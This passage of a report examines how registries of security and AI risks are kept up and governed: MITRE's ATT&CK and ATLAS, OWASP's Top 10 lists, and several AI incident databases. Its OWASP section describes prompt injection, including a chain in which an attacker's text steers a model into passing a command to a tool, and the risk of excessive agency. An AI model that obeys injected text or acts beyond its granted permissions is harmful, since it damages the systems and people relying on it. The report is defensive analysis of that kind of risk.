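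MITRE moved ATLAS to monthly releases during this period to deliver updates faster, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, May 2026). MITRE has also begun to publish "rapid response" reports on major AI security incidents. In February, Sundar (2026) announced an investigation of OpenClaw, an AI agent program.

A monthly release may contain little that is new. A copy of MITRE's May 2026 file had 101 techniques, the same number as the July file. MITRE may have improved existing entries between the two, but users cannot tell from the dates. The first seven techniques and sub-techniques in the July file were all last changed on 27 May 2026, which suggests that someone edited the whole file at once. Unlike Marlow's invented entry, these entries have no field for the date when anyone last checked the evidence.

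### What version 19 cost its users

For years, MITRE grouped hiding from security software and disabling it under a single ATT&CK tactic, Defense Evasion. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026) called it the framework's "most bloated tactic". In version 19, MITRE split it into Stealth, which covers avoiding detection while security tools keep running, and Defense Impairment, which covers disabling those tools or tampering with their records.

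The split changed codes as well as names. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) lists the main changes:

- Stealth kept the old tactic's code, TA0005, while Defense Impairment received a new one, TA0112.
- MITRE revoked the technique "Impair Defenses", T1562, and merged it and two of its sub-techniques into a new technique, T1685.
- The remaining sub-techniques of T1562 received new codes.
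- Some techniques now belong to both tactics, because attackers can use them for either purpose.

As D3 Security pointed out, "No adversary changed their behavior on April 28." The update created work only for defenders, who had to find every alarm, report and dashboard that used the old codes and decide where each one now belonged. Elastic customers had to use the version 19 categories for new rules, because Elastic's rule editor offers no others. They also needed permission to manage rules to change existing ones.

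The reuse of TA0005 is easier to miss than the revocation of T1562, because a search for T1562 leads to a notice that MITRE has revoked it. Suppose a hospital has 40 alarms labelled TA0005, of which 25 detect an intruder who is hiding and 15 detect one who is switching off security tools. If the hospital updates only the category's name, its dashboard will show 40 alarms for Stealth and none for Defense Impairment, and its managers might buy a product to fill a gap that doesn't exist. MITRE could have made this mistake less likely by retiring TA0005 too and issuing two new codes, but the hospital would then have had to relabel all 40 alarms instead of 15.

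MITRE did a good deal to limit the damage. D3 Security had discussed the plan in October 2025, six months ahead, and MITRE explained its reasons in March. It published a table converting old codes to new ones in two machine-readable formats. Its release notes list the replacement for each revoked entry, including nine techniques for attacking industrial control systems in the same release. Each entry also has its own version number, so users can tell a corrected typo from a substantial revision.

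MITRE also preserves the website for every version since the third, published in October 2018, so readers can still understand a report written under version 18 if its author recorded the version. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group that MITRE runs with member organisations, offers a tool called ATT&CK Sync for moving between versions. The tool's *Data Components* page shows the old and new wording of entries side by side. These aids make changes easier to find, but someone still has to decide what each of the hospital's alarms detects.

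MITRE had not finished adapting ATLAS by July. The ATLAS data file still had a tactic called Defense Evasion, last edited in April 2025 and linked to ATT&CK's TA0005, which is now called Stealth. The link still works fairly well despite the different names, because MITRE defines the ATLAS tactic as avoiding detection, which is what Stealth now covers.

### Who pays and who decides

MITRE's own editors decide what goes into both registries. It is less clear who funds the registries. MITRE runs six research centres for the US government and also has its own research program. When it announced a new advisory council for ATT&CK, MITRE (2026) listed "program sustainability" among the subjects for discussion, but did not state what ATT&CK costs or who funds it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether ATT&CK depends on a single contract, as CVE does.

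Companies contribute through the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which set up a project called Secure AI in 2024 so that its members could help expand ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 companies, including five banks, Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike, for their contributions. The project helped to add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, roughly a third of the 131 that ATLAS has gained since its launch. It also helped to add more than ten defensive measures and more than 20 case studies.

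That phase of the project ended with the April 2026 release, though the Center has committed to continuing the work. ATLAS had the same number of techniques in July as in May. Two months is too short to show that growth depends on the project, but it would be worth watching whether the count rises again in the next phase. The Center also has other work to staff. *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026) describes the Center's efforts to document the methods of fraudsters and of insiders who attack their own employers.

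Individual volunteers also contribute to ATT&CK. MITRE thanked about 60 people and organisations for help with the April 2026 release and 12 for the October one. The April list may be longer because MITRE moved many old entries that month and credited the people who had first supplied them.

The ATT&CK Advisory Council, formed in February 2026, is supposed to strengthen the long-term care of the registry. It advises on strategy, content, quality standards, openness and funding. MITRE calls it independent, but it "does not have governing authority over ATT&CK", and MITRE promises only to consider its recommendations. According to MITRE's *ATT&CK Advisory Council Members & Bios*, it has 13 members:

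| Employer | Members |
|---|---|
| Companies that sell security products or services (CrowdStrike, Google, Huntress, Microsoft, Recorded Future, Tidal Cyber) | 6 |
| Large users (HCA Healthcare, JPMorgan Chase, Target) | 3 |
| MITRE | 2 |
| CISA | 1 |
| Purdue University | 1 |

One of the MITRE members, Adam Pennington, leads ATT&CK and co-chairs the council that advises on it. This helps the council understand the editors' problems, but makes it less independent than its description suggests. Four of the other members' employers, CrowdStrike, HCA Healthcare, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft, also contributed to Secure AI. The council could still be useful if it published its advice, because users could then see when MITRE declined to follow it.

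### Whether one editor is better than many

A single editor can apply one set of definitions to every entry more easily than CVE's hundreds of numbering authorities can. MITRE could split Defense Evasion for everyone on the same day because no other organisation had to agree. It could also add a maturity label to ATLAS and apply it under one rule. If each contributor had rated its own discoveries, "demonstrated" might have meant different things in different entries.

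But having one editor has not kept ATT&CK and ATLAS entirely consistent. ATLAS has long had an entry for prompt injection. Version 20 of ATT&CK added prompt injection too, along with data theft through AI agents, according to a Japanese security news report by 三村 (2026), *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*. A security team can now label the same attack with a code from either registry. MITRE can link the two entries with the cross-references it already uses in ATLAS, which is easier than persuading a rival to do so, but its editors will have to update both entries together.

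Contributing companies may have too much influence over what MITRE lists. In September 2025 MITRE added 15 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS and credited Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, with helping to develop the ones about agents. Zenity has since publicised its part in the first update of 2026. ExecutiveBiz reported that MITRE worked with Microsoft on an earlier update about generative AI. A vendor has a reason to propose the attacks its product detects, since it can then advertise that the product covers them. But vendors also have researchers who see new attacks early, and MITRE would probably have been slower to cover AI agents without their help.

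None of this shows that a vendor has secured an entry it should not have. The maturity labels give some protection, because a defender can filter out techniques that no attacker has used in a real incident. The middle label, "demonstrated", gives less protection, since a vendor's own demonstration on a realistic system appears to be enough to earn it. MITRE could help by stating in each entry who supplied the evidence and whether anyone else has reproduced it.

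Both registries can also cover only what someone reports. ATT&CK depends on observed attacks, so it misses methods that victims never notice or choose not to disclose. ATLAS reduces this problem by accepting laboratory results, but this means it lists some attacks that may never happen. NIST (2026) instead reviewed the research literature and talked to experts to draft its classification of attacks on AI. It published the draft on 9 November, and anyone may comment until 18 December. Public comment gives outsiders a formal chance to point out omissions, but it takes weeks, and a registry updated monthly could have published a new entry in that time.

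Dependence on a single organisation is harder to remedy. As with CVE, if MITRE stopped work, copies of the existing entries would survive, but new entries would have no accepted publisher. Other users had made 26 linked copies (forks) of the ATLAS repository by April 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms' *mitre-atlas/atlas-data*.

MITRE updates some of its catalogues more often than others. CAPEC (Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification) is an older list of general ways to attack software. MITRE published version 3.9 in January 2023 and no new version in the next two years, during which it released four versions of ATT&CK. ATT&CK also used a simplified notation from another MITRE catalogue, the Cyber Analytics Repository, to describe how to detect attacks. In April 2024 MITRE replaced that notation in ATT&CK with query languages that security products use.

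The difference may be how much users depend on each list. MITRE cites a 2022 survey in which more than 80% of North American organisations called ATT&CK critical or very important to their security strategy, and companies such as Elastic have built its codes into their products. Many large organisations would complain within weeks if MITRE missed an ATT&CK release, whereas fewer products depend on a new edition of CAPEC. ATLAS is younger than either, and it has grown fastest while companies were helping to write it.

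## The OWASP lists: volunteers, sponsors and incident data

MITRE's staff decide what goes into ATT&CK and ATLAS, while OWASP leaves such decisions to volunteers, some of whom work for companies that sell security products. The volunteers have only ten entries to maintain in each Top 10 list, but they must agree on how to rank them.

### How a Top 10 is made

OWASP's oldest list covers flaws in web applications. Its editions are dated 2003, 2004, 2007, 2010, 2013, 2017, 2021 and 2025, with a four-year interval since 2013. The editors start with results that companies contribute from testing applications. For 2021 they chose eight categories from these results. They chose another two from a survey of practitioners, because testing tools find only the kinds of flaw they have already been programmed to detect.

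The web list's best-known entry is injection, in which a program mistakes an attacker's input for a command. Injection was the top risk in 2013 (Prince, *OWASP Lists Top 10 Most Critical Web Application Risks*, 2013) and dropped to third in 2021 (Rapid7, *OWASP Top 10 Deep Dive*, 2021). Testers had checked 94% of the applications in the 2021 data for some form of injection (Shoulder, *Injection*), so the editors could work out what share of tested applications had the flaw, as well as how many cases there were.

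The list for applications built on large language models is newer and changes faster. The first edition came out in August 2023, the second in November 2024 (labelled 2025) and the third in August 2026. Between the second and third editions, many developers moved from chatbots to agents, which can act on their own. OWASP responded by starting another list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025. On the language-model list, the risk of giving a model too much power stayed in sixth place until the August 2026 edition moved it up.

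Some readers then missed the new edition, although hundreds of people had helped to revise the list. In *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, Eric (2026) describes checking OWASP's website on 5 August and again a week later. Both times the list's main page still listed the 2025 edition as the latest, while another page on the same site offered the 2026 one.

The entry codes can also mislead, because OWASP numbers entries by rank. LLM07 meant "System Prompt Leakage" in 2025 and means "Misinformation" in 2026, and eight of the ten codes changed meaning this way. OWASP adds the year to each code, but this removes the ambiguity only if everyone who cites the code includes the year. In 2026, OWASP also replaced the links to other frameworks in each entry with a single appendix, which gives the version of each framework it used, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). This makes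 upkeep easier, because OWASP's editors will have one appendix to revise instead of ten entries when MITRE next renames a tactic.

### The open letter and the ZAP tool

In February 2023 leaders of OWASP projects, which include software as well as lists, sent an open letter to the foundation's board. Two board members signed it: Mark Curphey, who had founded OWASP in 2001, and Glenn ten Cate. The agenda for OWASP's *February 2023 Public Board / Leaders' Meeting* (2023) sets out the letter's five demands:

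1. Publish a plan that names the priority projects and explains how to fund them.
2. Give companies, governments and major sponsors a larger part in governance, while staying independent of vendors.
3. Raise enough money to sustain and improve the flagship projects, probably $5 million to $10 million a year for the signatories' projects alone.
4. Provide better infrastructure and services, so that project leaders can concentrate on their projects.
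5. Actively manage the projects and local chapters.

The signatories complained mainly that too little of the foundation's money reached its flagship projects. They wanted to pay developers, community managers and support staff. Assuming each person cost $200,000 a year, the sum they asked for would pay for 25 to 50 people.

The board scheduled a discussion of the letter and asked Curphey and ten Cate to lead it, focusing on practical ways to meet the demands. The agenda included a motion to change the "Web" in OWASP's name to "Worldwide", which passed 6–0, but no motion to adopt any of the five demands.

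The board had reason to be cautious about the fifth demand. Volunteers choose their own work, and some may leave if a central office starts choosing for them. Paying a few people can also discourage the others, who may wonder why they do similar work for nothing. Ostrom found that long-lasting groups usually gave most members a say in the rules, and a managed portfolio could reduce that say. But volunteers are least reliable for dull work such as upkeep. A foundation could pay for that work and let volunteers decide the content, which would meet much of the third demand without meeting the fifth.

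Simon Bennetts, who signed the letter, founded ZAP, a flagship OWASP project that tests websites by sending them simulated attacks. In August 2023 ZAP left OWASP for the Software Security Project, a new body under the Linux Foundation. The move did not secure its funding, and ZAP nearly shut down. In September 2024 Checkmarx, a company that sells security-testing software, hired ZAP's three leaders to work on it full time. ZAP is still free and open source.

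This supports the signatories' claim that a popular project can need paid staff. It gives less support to their remedy, because a company with a commercial interest in security testing kept ZAP going, and neither foundation did. Checkmarx is a heavy user in Olson's sense, and ZAP now depends on it much as CVE depends on CISA. Users can at least read ZAP's code and run it to check whether Checkmarx is steering it towards its own interests, whereas an employer's influence on a volunteer's vote is much harder to see.

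### The 2026 list for language models

OWASP (2026) says that hundreds of AI security experts produced the new language-model list, with research "grounded in thousands of real-world AI security incidents". Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told the security company ReversingLabs that this was the first edition with enough incident data to influence the ranking.

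Wilson's team collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, and found that 6,639 of the records (86%) had enough detail to sort. The community vote counted for three quarters of the result and the incidents for one quarter. The project's leaders said they limited the incidents' weight so that one unusual year could not outweigh practitioners' judgement.

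| Entry | What can go wrong | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text that the model reads changes its behaviour | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The system reveals confidential data | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | A model, data set or software component from elsewhere is unsafe | 3 | 4 |
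| Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the data that shapes the model | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs or stops the service | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | People or programs act on a believable wrong answer | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | Users extract instructions or other text meant only for the model | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the search index that supplies the model with documents | 8 | 9 |
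| Improper output handling | Another program trusts the model's output without checking it | 5 | 10 |

A risk can fall in the ranking without having shrunk. Improper output handling fell five places even though OWASP widened the entry to cover more kinds of unsafe output. Advait Patel, who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the entry fell because those above it had become more urgent.

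The vote and the incident data differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but it would not have made the list on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. They ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it was near the top in the incident data.

The invented scores below, out of 100, show how much the weighting matters.

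| Entry | Vote | Incidents | Vote counts for 75% | Vote counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 95 | 5 | 72.5 | 50 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Misinformation | 30 | 90 | 45 | 60 |

OWASP's weights, 75% for the vote and 25% for incidents, give prompt injection a score of 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 5 = 72.5 and misinformation a score of 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 90 = 45. Prompt injection is well ahead even though misinformation scores 18 times as high on incidents. Prompt injection would lose first place to sensitive information disclosure if the vote's weight fell below about 72%, and would also fall behind misinformation below about 57%.

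The real positions suggest that OWASP did not combine the two measures by taking a weighted average of each entry's positions in the vote and in the incidents. Prompt injection came first in one and no higher than eleventh in the other, so its average would be at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti describes sensitive information disclosure as the one entry on which the two measures fully agreed. If that means it was second in both, its average would be 2, and it would have come first in the combined list.

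So OWASP probably combined scores, and prompt injection's lead in the vote could be large enough to make up for its low incident count. Sensitive information disclosure would overtake it if its lead on incidents were more than three times prompt injection's lead in the vote. Those scores are needed to tell how secure first place is, because the rankings don't show the margins.

### Whether good defences explain the low count

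OWASP attributes the rarity of prompt injection in the records to a "defense effect", writing that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." This is reasonable, because good defenses can keep recorded incidents low while the threat remains serious.

But the argument could justify almost any ranking. OWASP cited the success of expensive defences to explain why prompt injection appeared rarely in the records, and it could have cited frequent appearances as evidence of danger. Its explanation therefore needs support from something other than the count.

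OWASP also advises developers to assume that attackers will fool the model, and to build the surrounding system "so that when the model is fooled – and it will be – nothing important breaks". Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. These statements are compatible with a defence effect only if the defences mostly limit damage after an attack has fooled the model. In that case, many successful injections would go unreported because they caused no harm.

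Programmers can reliably prevent the most common form of web injection by sending a database its commands and its data separately, so that it never treats data as a command. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that language models have no equivalent, since instructions and data reach the model together. A low count therefore cannot mean that developers have solved the problem in language models, and OWASP has some reason to keep the risk high on its list, though this does not show that defences caused the low count.

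Two other explanations concern the records. One is that classifiers may have filed prompt injections under their consequences. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) found 295 security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related tools. From those that affected relevant software, they drew a random sample of 100, which two of the researchers independently labelled using OWASP's 2025 categories, allowing more than one label per advisory. Prompt injection applied to 18 advisories, behind only supply chain (44) and excessive agency (20).

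At least 13 of those 18 also carried a label for improper output handling, excessive agency or both. In one typical sequence, an attacker's text influences the model, the model passes the text to a tool, and the tool runs it as a command. The advisories' standard weakness codes, such as "command injection", describe the last step and have no field for the model's part. If OWASP's classifiers relied heavily on these codes, or gave each record only one category, they would have missed many prompt injections.

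Shifat and colleagues' sample is small, covers only open-source software, and was chosen by keyword, which may have missed some advisories, so it cannot prove that OWASP's count was wrong. Still, prompt injection came third in their sample and outside the top ten in OWASP's much larger one. Defences alone can't easily explain that difference, since they should have kept attacks out of both samples.

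The other explanation is that the databases are poorly suited to prompt injection. Nobody can fully repair a model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads, so suppliers may treat it as a limitation of the technology rather than a flaw in their product, and never request an entry. A flaw can also get an entry before anyone has exploited it. A separate collection, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, counts disclosed flaws and researchers' demonstrations as incidents, alongside real attacks. Defences against attackers would do little to reduce the number of entries for flaws and demonstrations.

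The choice of databases probably affects misinformation's rank even more. Shifat and colleagues found no cases of misinformation in their 100 advisories, which is unsurprising because people do not usually report a wrong answer as a software flaw. Its high rank in OWASP's data therefore probably comes from the database of AI harms. Suppose half the records in a harm database concern misinformation and none in a vulnerability database do. Misinformation will make up 10% of a collection that draws 20% of its records from the harm database, and 40% of one that draws 80%, even if models mislead people no more often.

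Researchers could test OWASP's explanation in several ways.

| Test | Result if defences keep the count low | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People relabel a random sample of the 6,639 records, allowing several causes for each | Prompt injection remains rare | It becomes much more common |
| Companies share how many injection attempts they detect and how many succeed | Many attempts everywhere, with far more successes where defences are weak | Similar success rates whatever the defences |
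| Testers attack the same products with defences on and off | The defences prevent most of the harm | Most attacks do harm either way |
| Researchers compare public records with companies' private incident files | Harmful attacks are rare in both | They are common in the private files |

Relabelling would be the easiest place to start, because OWASP already has the records. The sample should include some of the 1,075 that the classifiers could not sort. These make up 14% of the collection, enough to put prompt injection on the incident list if most of them involved it. The second test would give the language-model list a measure of how many systems or attempts the reported cases came from, as the web list already has.

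### What sponsors pay for and how they might affect the list

At about the time of the new edition, F5 and WitnessAI became gold sponsors of OWASP's generative AI project, and Evoke Security and Mondoo became silver sponsors (OWASP, 2026). WitnessAI and Evoke Security both work on AI agent security. OWASP said in its September announcement that sponsors support its open-source research and community programs. Sponsors also gain publicity, and the announcement included praise from several of the companies that support the project. People downloaded the new list more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours. The project also runs a directory of AI security products.

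A sponsor can influence the list without asking for a higher ranking, because its employees may vote and may sincerely believe that the danger they work on every day is the most serious. The project's founder, Wilson, is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, another security company. Suppose 40% of voters work for vendors and score a risk 20 points higher than everyone else. That raises the average vote by eight points and the final score by six. In the invented example above, sensitive information disclosure trailed prompt injection by only 2.5 points, so six points could decide first place.

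Excessive agency is the obvious entry to check. Michael Bargury of Zenity, which secures AI agents, said in the announcement that its third place "tells enterprises where to start". Invicti, which sells security testing, called excessive agency's three-place rise the biggest on the list, although unbounded consumption rose four. But there is good evidence for ranking excessive agency highly. Bargury and Invicti both say the vote and the incident data agreed most clearly on this entry, and Shifat and colleagues, who work at universities, found it in a fifth of the advisories they studied.

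Any commercial bias may be easier to find among the risks that practitioners ranked low. Misinformation did badly in the vote even though it was prominent in the incidents. This could reflect commercial bias, because it is harder to sell a security product against misinformation than against an over-powerful agent. Security specialists might also rank it low because they are used to thinking about attackers, and a model can give a wrong answer without one. The rankings alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart, but a breakdown of the votes by type of employer could be.

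OWASP has some protection against commercial influence. At the 2023 meeting, its board acknowledged that its members came from "many competing organizations" and required anyone with a conflict of interest to disclose it and stay out of the discussion and the vote. That rule covers the board but not the hundreds of people who help rank risks. The size of the community also helps, because a single company would struggle to sway so many voters, though it helps less if many of them work for companies with similar products.

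The incident data is a further check, since vendors cannot change it by voting. But it counts for only a quarter of the ranking, and the people who choose the databases and categories can still influence the result. Agreement with other registries is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zenity also helped to write the ATLAS entries on AI agents. OWASP could make bias easier to detect by publishing each entry's vote and incident scores, and the votes grouped by type of employer. Readers could then recalculate the ranking without the vendors' votes.

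## AI incident and risk databases: how well they have been kept up

OWASP's editors took part of their incident data from a database of harms involving AI. Several organisations publish databases of this kind, and others collect predicted risks or technical flaws. The table compares four:

- The AI Incident Database records harms and near harms.
- The AI Risk Repository, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collects risks that other publications have described.
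- AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, lists failures of AI systems, such as a chatbot that a user has tricked into ignoring its safety rules.
- The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor tracks news of harms and possible harms for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

| | AI Incident Database | MIT AI Risk Repository | AVID | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steward | Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit | MIT AI Risk Initiative | AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a US non-profit | OECD expert group on AI incidents |
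| Who pays | Grants, donations and sponsors; a research institute supplies engineers | A research group at MIT hosts the team | The steward named no funder when it relaunched AVID | The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supports it |
| Date of check | 11 August 2026 | June 2026 | 17 March 2026 | 12 November 2026 |
| Latest update | 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 | Version 4, December 2025 | Reports dated 17 March 2026 | Entries dated 10 November 2026 |
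| How entries are checked | Editors apply written rules | One researcher extracts and classifies each risk; the team discusses unclear cases | Each report must have supporting evidence; software imports many of them | Language models classify news stories; the OECD does not verify them |
| What it leaves out | Harms that nobody has made public | Risks missing from published frameworks | New entries for recurring types of failure | Events the press ignores, and most later developments |

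All four databases had published something in the year before the check. But AVID added no reports in 2024, and MIT published two updates in 2025 after planning four.

### How a report becomes an incident

Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a news story or other report. An editor decides whether it describes an incident and whether the event already has a record. In March 2026 a delivery robot made by Serve Robotics crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago, and two days later a robot from another company, Coco, did the same. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the crashes as Incidents 1567 and 1568. A second article about the Serve crash would go under 1567. An article warning that such robots might someday injure a pedestrian would describe an "issue", because the injury had not happened.

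The editor also writes a title and description that a reader can follow without knowing the story. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to stop and consult detailed rules if the date is disputed, a source is incomplete or the record might name a child. Editors leave a note about any doubt that a colleague could not work out without one. An allegation is enough for an event to qualify, which is why many titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

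In July 2026 a page on the AI Incident Database's website listed only two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and the database's founder, Sean McGregor. It credited Atherton with contributing 902 incidents, more than half of the database's numbered incidents. The database's truck factor, the number of people whose loss would stall a project, is probably one by the measure that Avelino and colleagues applied to software. Researchers at Georgetown University and the University of California, Irvine, had also collected many incidents that the editors had yet to add. These details may be out of date, because the page still described a former board member as a director of OpenAI, a post she left in 2023.

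The editors have nonetheless increased their output, from about 30 new incidents a month in June and July 2025 to about 49 a month from May to July 2026. Their newsletter has become less frequent, so its schedule is a misleading guide to how well the database is kept up. According to the AI Incident Database's list of posts, the newsletter was mostly monthly until mid-2024, then came out every two months, and has been quarterly since late 2025.

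More entries do not necessarily mean more harm. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of fake election videos there and then searched back through the local press. Atherton warns readers not to treat clusters like this as a measure of how often harms occur.

### Money for projects and money for upkeep

In January 2026, McGregor appealed in *Funding the AIID* for "sustaining funding in addition to project funding". Project funding pays for something new, such as a study or an extra source of data, while sustaining funding pays people to read and label reports, fix bugs and keep the servers running. McGregor thought philanthropic grants were poorly suited to upkeep, but asked readers to get in touch if he was wrong.

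Open Philanthropy, a US funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a $100,000 grant to maintain the database. In February 2024 the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the safety organisation UL Research Institutes, also took on development of the software, as it announced in *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents*. This covers much of the engineering work, but the database still needs editors to decide what counts as an incident.

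McGregor reported more than 400,000 active users in 2025, a large number for such a small staff. The Open Philanthropy grant came to about 25 cents per user. Some of these users may be programs, since McGregor wondered whether AI agents were behind a surge in traffic. In November 2025 the servers sent out enough data to copy the whole database nearly 80,000 times. In December the traffic outgrew their free capacity, so heavier use raised the cost of upkeep without bringing in any money.

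Some companies were already profiting from the database's popularity. McGregor found that a Google search for its web address returned a full first page of company advertisements. These companies were free riders in Olson's sense, though their spending on advertisements suggests that they could afford to contribute.

As a remedy, McGregor proposes a one-year trial of paid partnerships with a few AI safety and compliance organisations, led by Trustible, which sells software for managing AI risks. Partners get early and guaranteed access to the data, a say in how the database develops, and the right to associate their brands with it. As with TAIR's subscriptions, paying users get new data sooner, but the money comes from a few businesses instead of hundreds of universities. Compliance companies have good reason to want current incident data because they can use it to show customers what might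 go wrong.

The partnerships could also create a conflict of interest, because a company with a say in the database's development might favour the harms its own product addresses, as security vendors might when they vote on OWASP's lists. The published editorial rules offer some protection, because outsiders can check entries against them. A one-year trial also brings back the problem of short grants unless enough partners renew. McGregor didn't say how much money the database needed, so outsiders cannot judge whether a few partners could cover it.

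Companies could contribute information as well as money, but they seldom do. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) says he expected companies and governments to collect and share incident data, but after eight years this has not happened as he hoped. He blames the law, because a company that writes an honest account of a harm may have to hand it over to someone who is suing. Companies' fear of this is understandable, since in March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. He thinks governments find it politically easier to collect data about security flaws than data that could expose powerful companies to lawsuits.

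McGregor bases his explanation on his own dealings with companies and officials, and no survey has tested it. If he is right, more editors could process public reports faster, but they would not fill the largest gap in the database, because companies would still keep their most detailed accounts of failures private.

### The MIT repository's growth and its method

MIT researchers build their repository from existing frameworks, which are published lists or classifications of AI risks. They have released four versions.

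| Date | Release | Risks | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Version 1 | About 770 | 43 |
| December 2024 | Version 2 | Over 1,000 | 56 |
| April 2025 | Version 3 | Over 1,600 | 65 |
| December 2025 | Version 4 | Over 1,700 | 74 |
| March 2026 | Journal article | 1,725 | 74 |

The last row comes from *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026). Most of the others come from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), which gives the total as "over 1,700" near the top and "over 1,600" further down. The second figure seems to be left over from version 3. The initiative's main page had the newer figure by June, but its About page still had the older one in November 2026. In a guidance file for AI assistants, the initiative tells them to check the linked pages before giving exact counts, but those pages disagree.

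The additions that MIT announced for each version don't quite match the total either. They add up to 1,870 (770 + 300 + 600 + 200), about 145 more than the 1,725 in the article. Rounding could explain the difference, or the team may have removed or merged some entries.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative planned quarterly updates to the repository in 2025, according to its *Repository Updates* (2024), but published only two, in April and December. According to the initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the repository still covered 74 frameworks in June 2026. Meanwhile the team had launched the AI Risk Navigator, a website for exploring its risks, incidents and policy documents together, and was preparing three more data sets. A research fellow built the Navigator with funding from Coefficient Giving. Project funding favours this kind of new work, but nothing shows that it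 delayed the repository's updates.

To add a framework, the team follows these steps:

1. Researchers or members of the public suggest a document, and at least one reviewer decides whether it meets the criteria. The team publishes its decisions.
2. One researcher copies out each risk with its source, category and subcategory.
3. The same researcher classifies its cause, such as whether a human or an AI system is responsible and whether the harm is intended.
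4. The researcher also assigns it to one of 24 subject areas, such as "False or misleading information", and refers unclear cases to the team.

The researcher records each risk as the source presents it, without adding interpretation. Readers can therefore trace every entry to a publication, but an entry may be as vague as its source. Two frameworks may describe the same danger in different words, so some of the 1,725 entries may be duplicates. Only one person classifies each new entry, so nobody knows how often a second person would agree.

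The more serious weakness is that the repository cannot include a risk that every framework missed. When it launched, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, announced that even the most thorough framework omitted about 30% of the risks found across all of them. That is a good reason to combine frameworks, but it doesn't measure how many risks they all missed. Suppose there are 100 real risks, the frameworks together describe 80, and the best one describes 56. The best framework then omits 30% of the known risks (24 of 80) but 44% of the real ones. The combined list still omits 20, and nobody can tell how many are missing by counting its entries.

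The method also makes the repository slow to include new risks. Someone has to observe a danger and put it in a framework, and MIT then has to find and process the document. A British government paper from 2023 entered the repository only in December 2025. Old risks can also stay in the repository for years, because adding newer frameworks does not show whether a concern from 2018 still applies.

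### AVID's gap and relaunch

AVID's founders modelled its main type of entry, the "vulnerability", on CVE. Each vulnerability describes a type of failure that could recur, and "reports" record particular examples of it. AVID has 13 vulnerabilities numbered in 2022, 27 in 2023 and none since. It has five reports from 2022, three from 2023, none from 2024 and 25 from 2025, 23 of them with the same date in May. The database had effectively lapsed by 2024, though it was still online.

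AVID's steward relaunched the database in early 2026 to cover only general-purpose AI, such as chatbots and agents. Majumdar announced 277 new reports in *What's New in AVID* and promised a release every one to two weeks. The 2026 list had reached 709 reports by 17 March.

Most of the growth came from automation. Software can turn automated test results into AVID reports, and at least 66 reports dated 17 March record separate tests of a single model, Essential AI's rnj-1-instruct. Another 58 repeat flaws that already had CVE codes, most of them published about a year earlier. The total therefore depends more on how many tests people have imported than on how many new dangers they have found.

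AVID has also stopped adding vulnerabilities. Majumdar explains that experts have not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is, and that AVID wants to help them settle on a definition. Stopping is a reasonable precaution, and AVID labels its older entries as belonging to its previous scope. But editors could use vulnerability entries to record that many reports showed the same failure. Until AVID resumes adding them, readers have to group hundreds of test results themselves.

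### The OECD's daily monitor

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has the newest entries of the four. On 12 November 2026 its latest entry was dated two days earlier. It had about 18,935 entries in total, more than 11 times the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database, partly because the OECD also counts "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm. This broad definition has recently covered a German official's forecast of job losses over 15 years and Microsoft's lobbying against a proposed US ban on Chinese data-centre parts.

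Software finds and classifies news stories for the OECD's AI incident monitor every day. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and that later articles are likely to become separate events. The AI Incident Database's editors would instead add a lawsuit filed a year later to the original incident. The OECD's software also writes each summary when the event first enters the monitor, so the summary may be wrong if the facts change.

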